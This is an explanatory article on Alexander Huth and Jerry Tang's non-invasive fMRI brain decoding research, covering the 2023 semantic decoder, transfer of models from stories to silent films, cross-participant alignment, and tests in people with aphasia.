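# Alexander Huth's work on cross-modal and cross-participant brain decoding

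## The 2023 decoder that the later work builds on

Brain decoding is the attempt to use recordings of a person's brain activity to work out what they are hearing, seeing or imagining. Its main medical purpose is to help people who can think clearly but cannot speak, for example after a stroke. Many such systems rely on electrodes that give a clean signal but must be surgically implanted.

Alexander Huth is a neuroscientist who studies how the brain represents meaning and works on decoding brain activity recorded from outside the skull. According to his website, he is an assistant professor of neuroscience and statistics at the University of California, Berkeley. He was at the University of Texas at Austin from 2017 to 2025, and Jerry Tang, then his doctoral student there, led the decoding work. The two still publish together. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*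 (Tang and Huth, 2026) lists Berkeley departments for Huth and an Austin department for Tang.

In May 2023, Tang, LeBel and colleagues presented a semantic decoder in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*. The decoder turns brain responses into continuous text with a similar meaning to what the person heard. The group's later work reuses most of the 2023 method and transfers models of this kind from stories to films and from one person to another.

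### What the scanner measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the firing of neurons indirectly, by tracking the blood that brings them oxygen. This blood supply changes over several seconds. The Austin scanner took one image of the brain every two seconds. Each image contains on the order of 100,000 voxels, each representing a cube of tissue 2.6 millimetres across.

Blood flow in the brain changes much more slowly than people speak, so a single brain image carries traces of up to about 20 words, according to Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model*, which compares the result to a long-exposure photograph of a busy pavement. The separate words cannot be computed from one such image, because many different sentences would leave nearly the same blur. But it is possible to take a sentence, calculate the blur it should produce, and compare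 that with the scan.

### Predicting the scan from the words

An encoding model does this calculation. It first turns each word into numbers that reflect its meaning in context. Tang and colleagues used GPT-1, a 2018 predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. They fed it each word with the five words before it and recorded the activity of the ninth of its twelve layers. This gives each word a list of 768 numbers, called its features, and words with related meanings tend to get similar lists. Because words come faster than images, a filter then resamples the lists to one per image.

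The model itself is a linear equation:

Y = Xβ

Y is a table of brain responses, with a row for each image and a column for each voxel. X is the table of features, also with a row for each image. For each voxel, the weights β give the amount by which each feature raises or lowers the voxel's response.

The blood response lags behind the words, so each row of X has to include what the person heard some seconds earlier. Sato and Kobayashi (2025), in *Decoding Semantic Representations in the Brain Under Language Stimuli*, rebuilt the decoder from the Austin group's public data, and their X holds four copies of the features, from two, four, six and eight seconds before the image. The fitting procedure puts more weight on the older copies for voxels that respond late, so nobody has to specify the lag in advance.

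Four copies of 768 features make 3,072 weights for every voxel, and many of the features rise and fall together. Ordinary regression copes badly with that. It may give one feature a huge positive weight and its near-twin a huge negative one, a combination that fits the noise in the training scans and then fails on new ones. Ridge regression instead picks the β that minimises

‖Y − Xβ‖² + α‖β‖²

where the first term is the prediction error and the second is a penalty on large weights. The number α sets how heavy the penalty is. In their 2026 paper Tang and Huth choose it by trial: they set aside about a fifth of the time points, fit the model to the rest with ten values of α between 10 and 1,000, repeat this with other time points set aside, and keep the value that best predicts the scans the model has not seen.

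### Turning predictions into text

In principle one could run every possible sentence through the encoding model and choose the one whose predicted response lies closest to the scan. There are far too many sentences for that. The decoder therefore tests only continuations that a language model considers likely, in a cycle:

1. A separate regression, on voxels in the auditory cortex, estimates how many words the person heard between one image and the next. This sets when the decoder adds a word. In Sato and Kobayashi's rebuild the estimates correlated with the true counts at 0.74.
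2. GPT-1 proposes next words for each text fragment that the decoder is holding. The team had first given the model further training on Reddit comments and on autobiographical stories that the participants did not hear in the scanner, so its proposals sound like somebody telling a story about their life.
3. The encoding model predicts the brain response to each extended fragment. The decoder then scores each fragment by how probable the real scan would be if that prediction were right, using the 10,000 voxels that the encoding model predicts best. A mismatch in a noisy voxel costs less than one in a reliable voxel.
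4. The decoder keeps the fragments with the best scores, drops the others and starts again.

Computer scientists call this procedure beam search. In an invented example of the scoring, the decoder has reached "she has not even started to", and the language model suggests "learn to drive" and "cook the dinner". The example uses just two voxels, one that responds to talk of vehicles and one that responds to talk of food. The scan shows 1.0 in the first and 0.1 in the second. For "learn to drive", the encoding model predicts 0.8 and 0.2, so the squared differences are 0.04 and 0.01, a total of 0.05. For "cook the dinner", it predicts 0.1 and 0.9, and the total is 0.81 + 0.64 = 1.45. The decoder keeps "learn to drive" because the prediction for that phrase fits the scan far better.

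The real decoder works word by word, and the blood response to a word is still arriving several seconds later. It therefore keeps several fragments at once (five in Sato and Kobayashi's version), because a fragment that looks second-best on the first image can turn out to fit best once the next images come in.

*Multilingual Brain Decoding Reveals Shared Cortical Semantic Geometry* (2026) keeps the same basic scheme, with a newer language model that proposes 96 continuations for each of 12 fragments. However, it reverses the comparison by first estimating semantic features from the scan and then looking for text whose features match.

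### What the decoder recovered

Three people each listened to about 16 hours of stories from *The Moth Radio Hour* and the podcast *Modern Love* over 15 sessions, and the team trained a separate decoder for each person. The team then tested the decoders on a ten-minute Moth story that was not in the training data, using brain responses from a single hearing.

At one point the narrator says "i don't have my driver's license yet". From the third participant's scans, the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet", the example that press coverage repeated. The paper's supplement also gives the text decoded for the same moment from the first participant, "i had to get my license to drive", and the second, "i decided to call a friend and ask him to drive". All three are about driving, and the second participant's is close to what happens next in the story, when a stranger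 offers the narrator a lift. The decoder did worse on other passages. Where the narrator describes living with a man who has a very bad temper, the third participant's text was "my dad was an alcoholic he was abusive to everyone", while the second's turned to what somebody does for a living.

The change from "I" to "she" is typical. Huth said the decoder "doesn't know who is doing what to whom", according to Science News' *Neuroscientists decoded people’s thoughts using brain scans*. It also misses names of people and places, probably partly because it can only output words that the language model proposes.

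The team scored paraphrases like these with BERTScore, which gives credit for similar meaning as well as for identical words. It uses a language model to assign each word in the true and decoded texts a vector that depends on the word's context. For each word of the true text, it finds the most similar vector in the decoded text, then averages these best matches, giving rare words more weight. The decoder can thus get credit for "drive" where the true text has "license". The team computed the score over 20-second windows of the story.

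A decoder's raw scores are nearly useless by themselves, because a good language model produces plausible text whatever the scanner records. In *The Capacity of Thought*, Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) put the 2023 decoder's BERTScore at about 0.81. They also built a different decoder around a newer language model, and it scored 0.77 over a whole story. This second decoder did no better with real scans than with every scan value set to zero. It picked the right next word out of 100 about 43 percent of the time, and did just as well with no brain data. A decoder therefore has to beat the text its language model would write on its own.

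Sato and Kobayashi made this comparison, using 300 texts generated without brain data as their chance level, and the rebuilt decoder scored above it for all three participants. Their results also show how much the language model contributes. The larger models Llama 3 and OPT predicted brain responses better than GPT-1 did but made worse decoders. For one participant, the version with the specially trained GPT-1 was above chance at 94 percent of time points by BERTScore, against 28 to 44 percent for the alternatives. (These scans were averaged over five hearings, so they were cleaner than those in the original test.) Sato and Kobayashi attribute the difference to the specially trained model's text already resembling Moth stories. Even the text it generated without a scan scored higher than what the other models decoded from real scans. Some of the resemblance between decoded and actual text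 therefore comes from genre, although the comparison with chance shows that the scans also contribute.

Scientific American reports that the original decoders performed above chance at 72 to 82 percent of time points. Above chance is a low bar, so this does not mean that they got three-quarters of the story right. UT Austin News' own release, *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People’s Minds* (2023), makes the more modest claim that the text closely matches the intended meaning "about half the time".

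The information is also present in more than one part of the brain. When the team decoded from each of three language-related regions alone, the results were much better than chance by most measures, according to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023).

Next, each participant silently imagined telling five one-minute stories, twice each, and the team applied the decoders it had trained on listening. The output was good enough to identify which of the five stories a person was imagining. That is much easier than decoding the story's words, and most of the decoded text bears little obvious relation to the stories. Occasionally, though, there is a resemblance. For a passage about circling Manhattan for a parking space ("i swing a right then at pell another right"), the second participant's decoder gave "turn left and right and then down a couple of floors".

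The silent films matter most for the later work. Participants watched animated Pixar shorts without sound, and the team compared the decoded text with the studio's audio descriptions for blind viewers. (The university's release mentions four films, but the supplement gives text for three, *La Luna*, *Presto* and *Partly Cloudy*.) Although the decoders had trained only on speech, parts of their output were closer to the descriptions than would be expected by chance. When a shooting star hits the moon in *La Luna*, the second participant's decoded text reads "i hear a crash and see a cloud of dust". Earlier in the film, while an old man gives a boy a hat, the text describes somebody pouring cheap beer. Accuracy was lower than for heard stories, and a reader with only the decoded text could not reconstruct the plot of any of the three films.

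Still, these viewers heard no speech, so the decoder cannot have been picking up its sounds. Huth said at the press briefing that the films had surprised him more than the imagined stories: "I think we are decoding something that is deeper than language." A viewer may silently narrate a film, and the decoded text alone cannot rule that out. The simpler reading is that hearing about an event and watching it produce partly the same semantic representation, meaning brain activity that reflects what a stimulus is about, whatever its modality (here, speech or film).

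### Sixteen hours in the scanner, and speech the user must understand

Each of these decoders was a within-participant model that worked only for the person whose scans had trained it, and the team counted its failure on other people as a privacy protection. Each new person therefore needed those 16 hours of scanning. Decoders trained on a single one-hour session decoded some stretches of the test story better than chance, but not consistently. The size of the regression helps explain this, since an hour of scanning yields 1,800 images, fewer than the 3,072 weights that each voxel needs, while 16 hours yield 28,800.

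In 2023 it was unclear whether data from other people could reduce the amount of scanning each person needed. Martin Schrimpf, a neuroscientist at the Swiss institute EPFL who was not involved in the study, guessed that decoders would need less tailoring as researchers found what brains have in common. Huth instead expected more accurate models to need more precise tailoring to each person. Some later evidence favours scanning a few people for longer. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025), which used 13.5 hours of data from each of eight participants, found that adding data per person helped more than adding people.

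The other limit is that not everyone can provide useful training data. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, point out that many people who have lost the ability to produce language, for instance through aphasia, also have trouble understanding it. Sixteen hours of radio stories are of little use for training a decoder if the listener cannot follow them, though that person may still be able to follow a silent film.

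## Predicting brain responses to films from a model trained on stories

A silent film can replace a spoken story as training material only if the brain responds to both in similar ways. The text that the 2023 decoder produced for the Pixar films suggested that it does, but decoded text is a poor measure of this similarity because a language model supplies the wording. In *Brain encoding models based on multimodal transformers* (NeurIPS 2023), Tang, Du and colleagues, with Huth as senior author, measured the similarity voxel by voxel using encoding models and decoded no text.

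Huth and his colleagues fit an encoding model to a person's responses to stories and use it to predict the same person's responses to films. Suppose a voxel responds strongly whenever a story mentions an animal. The weights from the stories will predict its response to a wildlife clip if it also responds to the sight of animals, but not if it responds only to speech.

### Describing words and film frames with the same numbers

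The GPT-1 features in the 2023 decoder exist only for text, so a model built on them cannot handle a film frame. Earlier comparisons of encoding models for language and vision relied on hand-annotated stimuli. Tang and colleagues instead computed their features with BridgeTower, a multimodal transformer trained on paired text and images. Its text branch started out as the language model RoBERTa and its image branch as the vision model ViT. The early layers process text and images separately, and the later layers combine them. Training on tasks such as matching captions to pictures should make the features for the sentence "a dog is chasing a cat" resemble the features for a picture of that scene.

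The team ran the stories and the films through BridgeTower separately. They gave the model each word with the 20 words on either side of it and no picture, and each film frame with no text. They then averaged the film results over the 30 frames in every two seconds. Both procedures produced lists of 768 numbers.

The two kinds of list still do not line up. BridgeTower passes text and images through different matrices, so the twelfth number for a word need not mean the same as the twelfth number for a frame. To translate between them, the team used Flickr30K, a public collection of photographs with captions. They computed text features for the captions and image features for the photographs, then used ridge regression to find a matrix M that predicts a caption's features from those of its photograph. No brain data enter this step. The predicted response to a film is then

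Ŷ_film = X_film M β_story

where X_film holds the features of the film frames, M translates them into text features, and β_story holds the weights fitted to the story scans. As in the 2023 decoder, the features enter the model at four delays. For predictions in the other direction, the team fitted weights to the film scans and used a second matrix to translate text features into image features. They also repeated the analysis with KD-VLP, a multimodal transformer that passes text and images through the same matrices, and there they could leave out the translation.

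The scans came from five people in an earlier experiment at Berkeley. Each person listened with closed eyes to ten stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, just over two hours in total. They also each watched two hours of silent video, made up of 10- to 20-second clips, while keeping their eyes on a dot in the middle of the screen.

### Transfer from stories to films, and back

The score for each voxel is the correlation between its predicted and actual responses over time. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means no relation, and a negative score means the actual response tends to fall when the predicted response rises.

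Models trained on stories had positive scores for films in many parts of the parietal, temporal and frontal cortex, where earlier studies had found that activity reflects meaning. To judge the size of these scores, the team divided them by the scores of a model trained on other film scans from the same person. The story-trained model often scored nearly as high as the film-trained one outside visual cortex but much lower within it, which is unsurprising because visual cortex responds to the visual structure of a scene.

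Transfer from films to stories was weaker. Film-trained models had some success outside auditory cortex, but even there they performed well below models trained on stories. Tang and colleagues saw similar patterns in all five people and with a larger version of BridgeTower.

The difference between the two directions may come from the material. The stories cover both abstract topics, such as emotions, and concrete ones, such as places, whereas the clips show mostly concrete things. A model trained on film scans cannot learn how a voxel responds to ideas that the films never evoke. The stories also develop over many minutes, while no clip lasts longer than 20 seconds. Tang and colleagues name both differences as possible confounds and call for an experiment with matched stories and films.

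A later experiment in Toulouse used well-matched material, though it consisted of photographs and written captions. In *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues scanned six people who each saw more than 8,000 photographs and captions of everyday scenes, for two and a half seconds apiece. Their decoders predict the features of what a person saw from a scan. The score is how often the predicted features are closer to those of the right item than to those of a wrong one, so guessing gives 50 percent. Decoders trained on captions scored 73.3 percent on photographs, and decoders trained on photographs scored 68.0 percent on captions. Nikolaus and colleagues take this as support for the asymmetry in the NeurIPS paper.

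The Toulouse results give weaker support than they appear to. The group's averages imply that decoders trained and tested on the same modality scored about 88 percent for photographs and about 72 percent for captions. Decoders trained on captions scored 73 percent on photographs, slightly better than on captions, probably because photographs produce a clearer signal in the scanner. The NeurIPS paper compares each transfer score with the score of a decoder trained and tested on the target modality. By that standard the Toulouse asymmetry reverses, with transfer scores of 68 percent against 72 for captions and 73 against 88 for photographs. It is still unknown whether, with equal material, training on language predicts visual responses better than training on vision predicts responses to language.

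### Opposite responses in visual cortex

In visual cortex, many scores were negative in both directions. A voxel with negative scores might respond more than usual when a person sees a face and less than usual when a story mentions one. Tang and colleagues call this inverted tuning and cite earlier reports that visual cortex behaves this way when people think about things they are not looking at.

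Some voxels will have negative scores by chance. To check whether the inversion was systematic, the team set aside one scan at a time, used the others to find the voxels with negative scores, and multiplied those voxels' weights by −1 before predicting the scan they had set aside. This raised the mean correlation from 0.0053 to 0.0230 for models trained on stories and tested on films, and from 0.0031 to 0.0097 for models trained on films and tested on stories. Flipping the signs would not have improved predictions for a new scan if the negative scores had been noise.

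However, the corrected figures rely on both modalities, since correcting a story-trained model requires film scans to learn which voxels to flip. The cause of the inversion is unknown, and in 2026 Tang and Huth wrote more cautiously that visual cortex might not encode shared representations during language processing at all.

The average correlation of 0.0230 is very low partly because it covers every voxel in the cortex, including the many that process neither language nor vision. Before the correction, negative correlations also cancelled positive ones. The team predicted responses to a single hearing or viewing, which are much noisier than the averages over repeated presentations used in many earlier studies. Two hours of scans is also little training data. The averages are useful for comparing models on the same voxels, but they give little idea of how well transfer works in the regions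 where it works best.

### How much multimodal training helps

In one comparison, the team replaced BridgeTower's features with those of RoBERTa and ViT, the separately trained text and image models from which BridgeTower started, and again fitted a linear map between the two sets of features on Flickr30K.

| Mean correlation over all of cortex | Stories to films | Films to stories |
|---|---|---|
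| BridgeTower, before the sign correction | 0.0053 | 0.0031 |
| BridgeTower, after the sign correction | 0.0230 | 0.0097 |
| RoBERTa and ViT | 0.0219 | 0.0074 |

BridgeTower did better in both directions, and Tang and colleagues conclude that multimodal training teaches it connections between words and images that a linear map misses. The gain was about 30 percent from films to stories, but 5 percent and barely significant from stories to films. The test statistic for the smaller gain was t(4) = 2.1377, just above the threshold of about 2.132 for a one-sided test with five people. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that BridgeTower is worse, would require 2.776.

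Most of the transfer from stories to films does not depend on multimodal training. Separately trained models with a linear map between them reached 95 percent of BridgeTower's score. Some training is necessary, since a BridgeTower with random weights did far worse. The Toulouse results are consistent with this, since decoders that used features from the text-only model GPT-2 scored 85.3 percent, compared with 85.7 percent for the best multimodal features.

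### People and places

To find out what kind of information transfers, the team used principal components analysis to find the directions in which voxels' weights in the story-trained model vary most. The direction of greatest variation separates people and social interactions from places and objects. When the team placed the Flickr30K photographs along this direction, pictures of people tended to fall at one end and natural scenes and other places at the other.

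The team then tested whether voxels keep their positions when the model is trained on films instead of stories. They took the 10,000 voxels that the story-trained and film-trained models both predicted best, and compared each voxel's position in the two models. The positions were significantly correlated along three of the ten leading directions, including the one that runs from people to places. In another 10,000 voxels, which only one of the two models predicted well, the positions were not significantly correlated along any of the ten.

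The transfer is unlikely to be a statistical accident, because the shared directions appear in the voxels where one would expect them. But the difference between people and places is coarse. A model could predict a fair amount of the response to a film from little more than whether a person is on the screen, without any information about the plot.

### Whether the shared patterns are abstract

*Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* (Airhart, 2025) quotes Huth on a later decoder, which his team adapted to new people using silent films. Huth said that what it decodes "isn't actually language" but "something above the level of language" that does not depend on the modality of the input. He added that "our brain treats both kinds of story as the same."

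The last sentence goes further than the NeurIPS results, in which visual cortex responds in opposite ways to stories and films. The rest is harder to assess, because a story and a film could produce similar brain activity without a representation that is independent of both language and vision. Listeners may picture what they hear, which would engage visual processes, and viewers may silently put what they see into words, which would engage linguistic ones.

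A reviewer of the Toulouse study for the journal eLife raised this objection under the heading "Shared decoding ≠ abstraction". The study's main result was that decoders trained on both photographs and captions, which the group calls modality-agnostic, averaged 81.9 percent over the two kinds of test, compared with 78.2 percent for decoders trained only on photographs and 72.5 percent for those trained only on captions. The modality-agnostic decoders were also the best at identifying scenes that people imagined, but only by two to three percentage points. Patterns common to photographs and captions were widespread, especially in the left hemisphere, and were strongest around the border of the temporal and parietal lobes.

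In their reply, Nikolaus and colleagues accepted that none of this establishes abstraction. They renamed the patterns "modality-invariant", meaning only that they overlap substantially between modalities, and left open whether the overlap consists of abstract concepts. They also pointed out that the overlap would be real even if it came from people picturing what they read. If a decoder trained on photographs can identify a scene that someone pictures while reading, picturing the scene must produce some of the same activity as seeing it.

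Another reviewer doubted that training on both modalities makes a decoder rely more on shared patterns. The group answered that adding brain scans of people viewing photographs improved the decoding of captions, which could not happen if the decoder used only patterns specific to captions. This is a good argument that shared patterns exist and that the decoder uses some of them, but it doesn't show what those patterns represent.

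The Toulouse experiment was also unusually likely to encourage participants to picture the captions and describe the photographs to themselves. They had to press a button when an item matched the one before it, even if one was a photograph and the other a caption, so it helped to translate between them. The five people in the NeurIPS study had no such task, but they could still have pictured the stories, and listening with closed eyes may have made that easier.

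The evidence against silent narration is stronger than the evidence against picturing. Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, generated written descriptions from the brain activity of six people as they watched short videos. The descriptions identified the right video among 100 candidates about half the time. Leaving out the language network, the set of frontal and temporal areas that process language, barely reduced this accuracy, and decoding from the language network alone did not work well. If the decoder had relied on silent narration, one would expect the opposite. But Horikawa trained and tested the decoder on videos, so the result does not show that the information it used is what stories and films share.

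The language network responds to films. In *The Language Network Reliably “Tracks” Naturalistic Meaningful Nonverbal Stimuli*, Sueoka, Paunov and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the network's activity in one person followed the average of other people's. The mean correlation was 0.295 for speech, 0.164 for material with meaning but no words, such as silent films and animations, and 0.016 for material with neither, such as music. They consider it unlikely that viewers narrating the films to themselves explains the result, because people who are only watching have no reason to narrate. The correlation also stayed above zero when they removed the moments of strongest activity. This rules out occasional bursts of narration, but continuous narration is harder to exclude.

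The negative scores in visual cortex are evidence against the simplest version of the picturing explanation, in which hearing about a scene weakly repeats the response to seeing it. Listeners may still picture scenes using other brain regions. In the Toulouse data, the regions with shared patterns overlapped considerably with those from which the group could decode imagined scenes. Huth's claim that the decoded content is not language is therefore fairly well supported, but his claim that it is independent of modality is not yet. This distinction matters less for building a decoder because, as Nikolaus and colleagues note, a decoder that has to work in both modalities needs only overlapping patterns, whatever produces them.

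## Adapting a decoder to a new person with about an hour of scans

A decoder's weights are tied to particular voxels, and no two brains match voxel for voxel. Software can stretch one person's scan until its anatomy lines up with another's, but Wang, Ho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli* that people still differ in exactly which spots respond to what. Functional alignment instead matches two brains by how they respond to the same stimuli. At a conference in August 2024, Tang and Huth presented a decoder that uses functional alignment. They published the full study, *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, in Current Biology in February 2025.

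They distinguish reference participants, who spend many hours in the scanner, from the goal participant, the new person who will use the decoder. The conference paper by Tang and Huth describes the following steps:

1. Each reference participant listens to 10 hours of stories, and the team uses these scans to train a decoder by the 2023 method.
2. The reference participants and the goal participant all hear the same smaller set of stories, or watch the same silent films.
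3. A linear regression on these shared scans produces a converter, which predicts the activity of each reference voxel from the goal participant's voxels.
4. The goal participant hears a new story. The converter turns each scan into an estimate of what the scanner would have recorded from the reference participant.
5. The reference participant's decoder turns the estimated scans into text. Each reference participant has their own converter and decoder, and the team combines the predictions so that the text depends less on the peculiarities of one brain.

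The converter comes from research on images by Yukiyasu Kamitani's laboratory in Kyoto. Earlier studies had aligned brains using the same modality they used to train the decoder. Tang and Huth trained their decoders on stories and tried using films to align the brains.

### A converter with two voxels per person

In an invented example, each brain has only two voxels. The reference participant's first voxel responds to vehicles and the second to food, as in the earlier example of "learn to drive". The goal participant's first voxel responds weakly to food, and the second responds to both food and vehicles. The two people watch a film with two scenes:

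| Scene | Goal voxel 1 | Goal voxel 2 | Reference voxel 1 | Reference voxel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car drives past | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A family eats dinner | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The regression looks for weights that turn the goal participant's columns into the reference participant's. Here two equations do it exactly:

r₁ = g₂ − 2g₁

r₂ = 2g₁

where g₁ and g₂ are the goal participant's voxels and r₁ and r₂ are the estimates for the reference participant.

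Later the goal participant hears a story, and the scan shows 0.1 and 1.1. The converter gives r₁ = 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9 and r₂ = 0.2. The reference participant's encoding model predicts 0.8 and 0.2 for "learn to drive", so the squared differences add up to 0.01. It predicts 0.1 and 0.9 for "cook the dinner", so the squared differences add up to 1.13. The decoder keeps "learn to drive", although it was never trained on data from this person listening to speech.

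The regression needs only pairs of scans from the same moments of a stimulus, with no transcript or description of the content, so the stimulus can be a silent film. Like the transfer of encoding models from stories to films, though, this method works only for voxels that respond to the same things in both modalities.

The Kyoto group has since found a way to train the converter for images without shared stimuli. Wang and colleagues start with a decoder that predicts a picture's visual features from one person's scans. They then adjust the converter until this decoder, given a second person's converted scans, outputs the features of the picture that person was viewing. Accuracy was about as good as when both people had seen the same pictures. The method also worked on scans from different laboratories. They tested it mainly on images, with a preliminary analysis of natural sounds.

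### How much a converted decoder recovers

Each of the three participants in the conference experiment took a turn as the goal participant, with the other two serving as references. Tang and Huth could use up to 320 minutes of stories and 70 minutes of silent films for alignment. They tested the decoders on scans from a single hearing of a story they had not used for alignment or training.

Tang and Huth first compared transferred decoders with within-participant decoders trained on the same amount of data from the goal participant. They tested about 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 minutes of stories, and between 8 and 64 minutes of films. The transferred decoders did better with both. The film comparison is somewhat unfair to the within-participant decoders, which need words to train on. Tang and Huth supplied these words by transcribing the films' audio descriptions, which are short and leave out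 much of what is on the screen, whereas the converter learns directly from brain responses to the films.

The harder comparison was with a decoder trained on 10 hours of the goal participant's own scans, which the conference paper treats as the ceiling:

| Decoder | Scans from the goal participant | Standard deviations above chance | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-participant | 10 hours of stories | 15.3 | 100 percent |
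| Transferred, aligned with stories | 70 minutes of stories | 9.2 | 60 percent |
| Transferred, aligned with films | 70 minutes of films | 8.3 | 54 percent |

Each score shows how far the decoded text's average BERTScore is above chance, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread) of the chance scores. If the chance scores averaged 0.790 with a standard deviation of 0.002 (invented figures), the within-participant decoder's average BERTScore would be 0.821, and the transferred decoders' would be 0.808 and 0.807. The conference paper describes both transferred decoders as reaching "over half" of the ceiling, meaning that they covered over half the distance from chance to the best available decoder. They did not necessarily recover half of the story, or half as many correct words. A score of 8.3 standard deviations is very unlikely to be luck, but a small improvement in the text can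 produce it if the chance scores are close together.

The converted decoders were less precise and less consistent. Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts* gives an example from the journal paper. The speaker in the test story says "I'm a waitress at an ice cream parlor" and adds that she knows this is not where she wants to be. The decoder aligned with films produced "I was at a job I thought was boring", followed by a complaint about having to take orders. It recovered her unhappiness with the job and perhaps some hint of waitressing, but not the ice cream parlor. Live Science describes the transferred decoders as only slightly less accurate than the originals. That description is generous if the journal paper's scores resemble those in the conference paper.

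Aligning with films instead of stories lowered decoding performance by only 0.9 standard deviations, even though the test was a story. For people who cannot follow speech, this small difference matters more than how far the decoder fell short of the ceiling.

### Tests in people with aphasia

Aphasia often follows a stroke, which may have destroyed some of the tissue that a converter would use. In their 2025 study, Tang and Huth therefore simulated the lesions of people with aphasia in scans from healthy participants. Airhart reports, without giving scores, that the decoder could still turn the story the participants were following into continuous text. This kind of simulation can remove the signal from damaged areas, but it can't show how a stroke changes the way surviving areas respond or how much of a story the person understands.

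Maya Henry, who directs the Aphasia Research and Treatment Lab at Austin, told The Daily Texan that the next step was to recruit patients (*UT researchers develop AI brain decoder with promising uses for aphasia patients*, 2025). The first results came that September in a conference poster, *Mapping and decoding semantic representations in aphasia after stroke*. Tang, Millanski and colleagues (2025) scanned two people with aphasia and three healthy controls. One patient had mild to moderate aphasia that mainly affected speaking. The other had severe difficulty with both producing and understanding language, as well as a motor speech impairment.

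The team transferred decoders from the healthy controls to the patients and tested them on new films and stories. The decoders recovered the gist of both, according to the poster's abstract, which reports no scores. In the parts of the cortex undamaged by stroke, concepts were also arranged much as they were in the controls.

However, the team aligned the brains using one hour of films and three hours of stories. The poster therefore does not show that an hour of silent films alone is enough for people with severe aphasia, whom the film method is meant to help.

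In April 2026 the group followed this with a preprint, *Decoding concept representations in aphasia after stroke*, on participants with different forms of aphasia. The decoders produced word sequences that could describe what the participants were hearing about, seeing or imagining. When the participants processed material without language, their brains responded to concepts in largely the same way as healthy brains and carried similar amounts of information.

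Of these, the imagined material is closest to what a patient would need, because the words have to come from the person's own thoughts, but it is also the hardest to check. *Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia*, a separate 2026 study, asked participants to think silently about the features of a concept, and acknowledges that the experimenters could not verify their thoughts. It also notes that people with aphasia care most about everyday conversation, and calls for research to move from single words to sentences and longer exchanges. The preprint's continuous text partly answers that call, but describing an imagined scene is still easier than expressing a request or an opinion that nobody else knows in advance.

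### Mapping a new brain with 24 minutes of stories

In September 2026 Tang and Huth used the same approach to map which concepts each part of a person's brain responds to. Such maps could help surgeons decide where to place electrodes, or help doctors monitor disorders that affect thinking. Making one normally requires training an encoding model on many hours of scans.

The converter in this study runs in the opposite direction to the decoder's. A decoder receives scans from the goal participant and has to turn them into reference scans. An encoding model has to predict the goal participant's scans, so its converter goes from reference voxels to goal voxels. Tang and Huth call this converter γ, and the new encoding model is

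β = β_R γ

Here β_R holds the weights from the stimulus features to the reference voxels, and γ holds the weights from the reference voxels to the goal voxels. Their product gives the weights from the features to the goal voxels. In the two-voxel example, goal voxel 1 equals half of reference voxel 2, and goal voxel 2 equals the sum of both reference voxels. If a feature for edible things has a weight of 0 in reference voxel 1 and 0.6 in reference voxel 2, the transferred model gives it a weight of 0.3 in goal voxel 1 and 0.6 in goal voxel 2.

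Four healthy people took part, each serving in turn as the goal participant with the other three as references. Tang and Huth split each person's 10 hours of story scans in half. They used five hours to train the reference models and the other five to train a full model of the goal participant's own brain, then checked the transferred model against that full model.

With 24 minutes of stories from the goal participant, the transferred model's map captured most of the detail in the full model's map. The map from a within-participant model trained on the same data was much cruder. It separated concrete from abstract concepts, but it labelled as "social" several regions that the full model divides among social, mental, violent and person-related concepts. With 20 minutes of silent films, the transferred map still showed many of the details, except in visual and auditory cortex, while the within-participant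 map didn't reliably show any of them.

Tang and Huth measured the similarity between the models by using each one to simulate every voxel's response to 10,470 words, then listing the 20 words with the strongest responses. The transferred models' lists could share over 10 percent of their words with the full model's, or just over two words in 20, compared with 0.19 percent by chance. Only exact matches counted, so "mother" in one list did not match "mom" in the other. Tang and Huth also compared the ranking of all 10,470 words and the accuracy of predictions for a new story, and the transferred models beat the within-participant ones on both measures.

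Transfer needs surprisingly little data, given that the converter is also a large regression. Tang and Huth used the 10,000 best voxels from each reference participant, so with three participants the converter has 30,000 weights for every goal voxel. Twenty-four minutes of scanning yields only 720 images. Their explanation is that the reference participants' brain responses are closer than word features to how the goal participant's brain represents a story. If two moments in a story have quite different words but evoke similar responses in the reference participants, they will probably evoke similar responses in the goal participant too. The converter can use this similarity from the start, whereas a within-participant model has to learn it. The link between those responses and words comes from the hours of reference scans.

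More reference data improved the maps without more scanning of the goal participant. Tang and Huth varied the amount of extra story data from each reference participant between 60 and 240 minutes. All three measures rose, although most of the gain in predicting the new story came by 120 minutes. Adding reference participants also helped, the second more than the third. Tang and Huth suggest that it may be better for each reference participant to hear different stories. They also recommend a larger and more varied reference group, because a converter can only build the goal participant's responses from patterns that occur in the reference participants' brains.

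### When data from other people helps

These results seem to conflict with *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants*, which found no benefit from pooling participants. The study used the Austin group's public recordings of eight people, three with 13.5 hours of training data each and five with about four hours each. Its decoders had to identify which of about 2,000 passages a person was hearing, and an answer counted as correct if the right passage was among the decoder's top ten choices. Decoders trained on a single person were correct 27 percent of the time for the three people with the most data and 6 percent for the other five.

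The researchers then trained shared neural networks on every combination of the eight people, with a separate first layer for each person to translate their scans into a common form. Small networks gained very little from this, and large ones sometimes did worse than a decoder trained on one person. Whether the people had heard the same stories also made almost no difference.

In the comparison across all eight people, the researchers used about four hours of scans from each person, leaving out the extra recordings from the three with the most data. Tang and Huth's method is meant for a different situation, where the reference participants have many hours of scans and the goal participant has an hour or less. In the 2026 mapping study, the advantage of story-based transfer shrank as the goal participant supplied more data, so someone with four hours of their own scans has less to gain from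 other people's scans than someone with 24 minutes.

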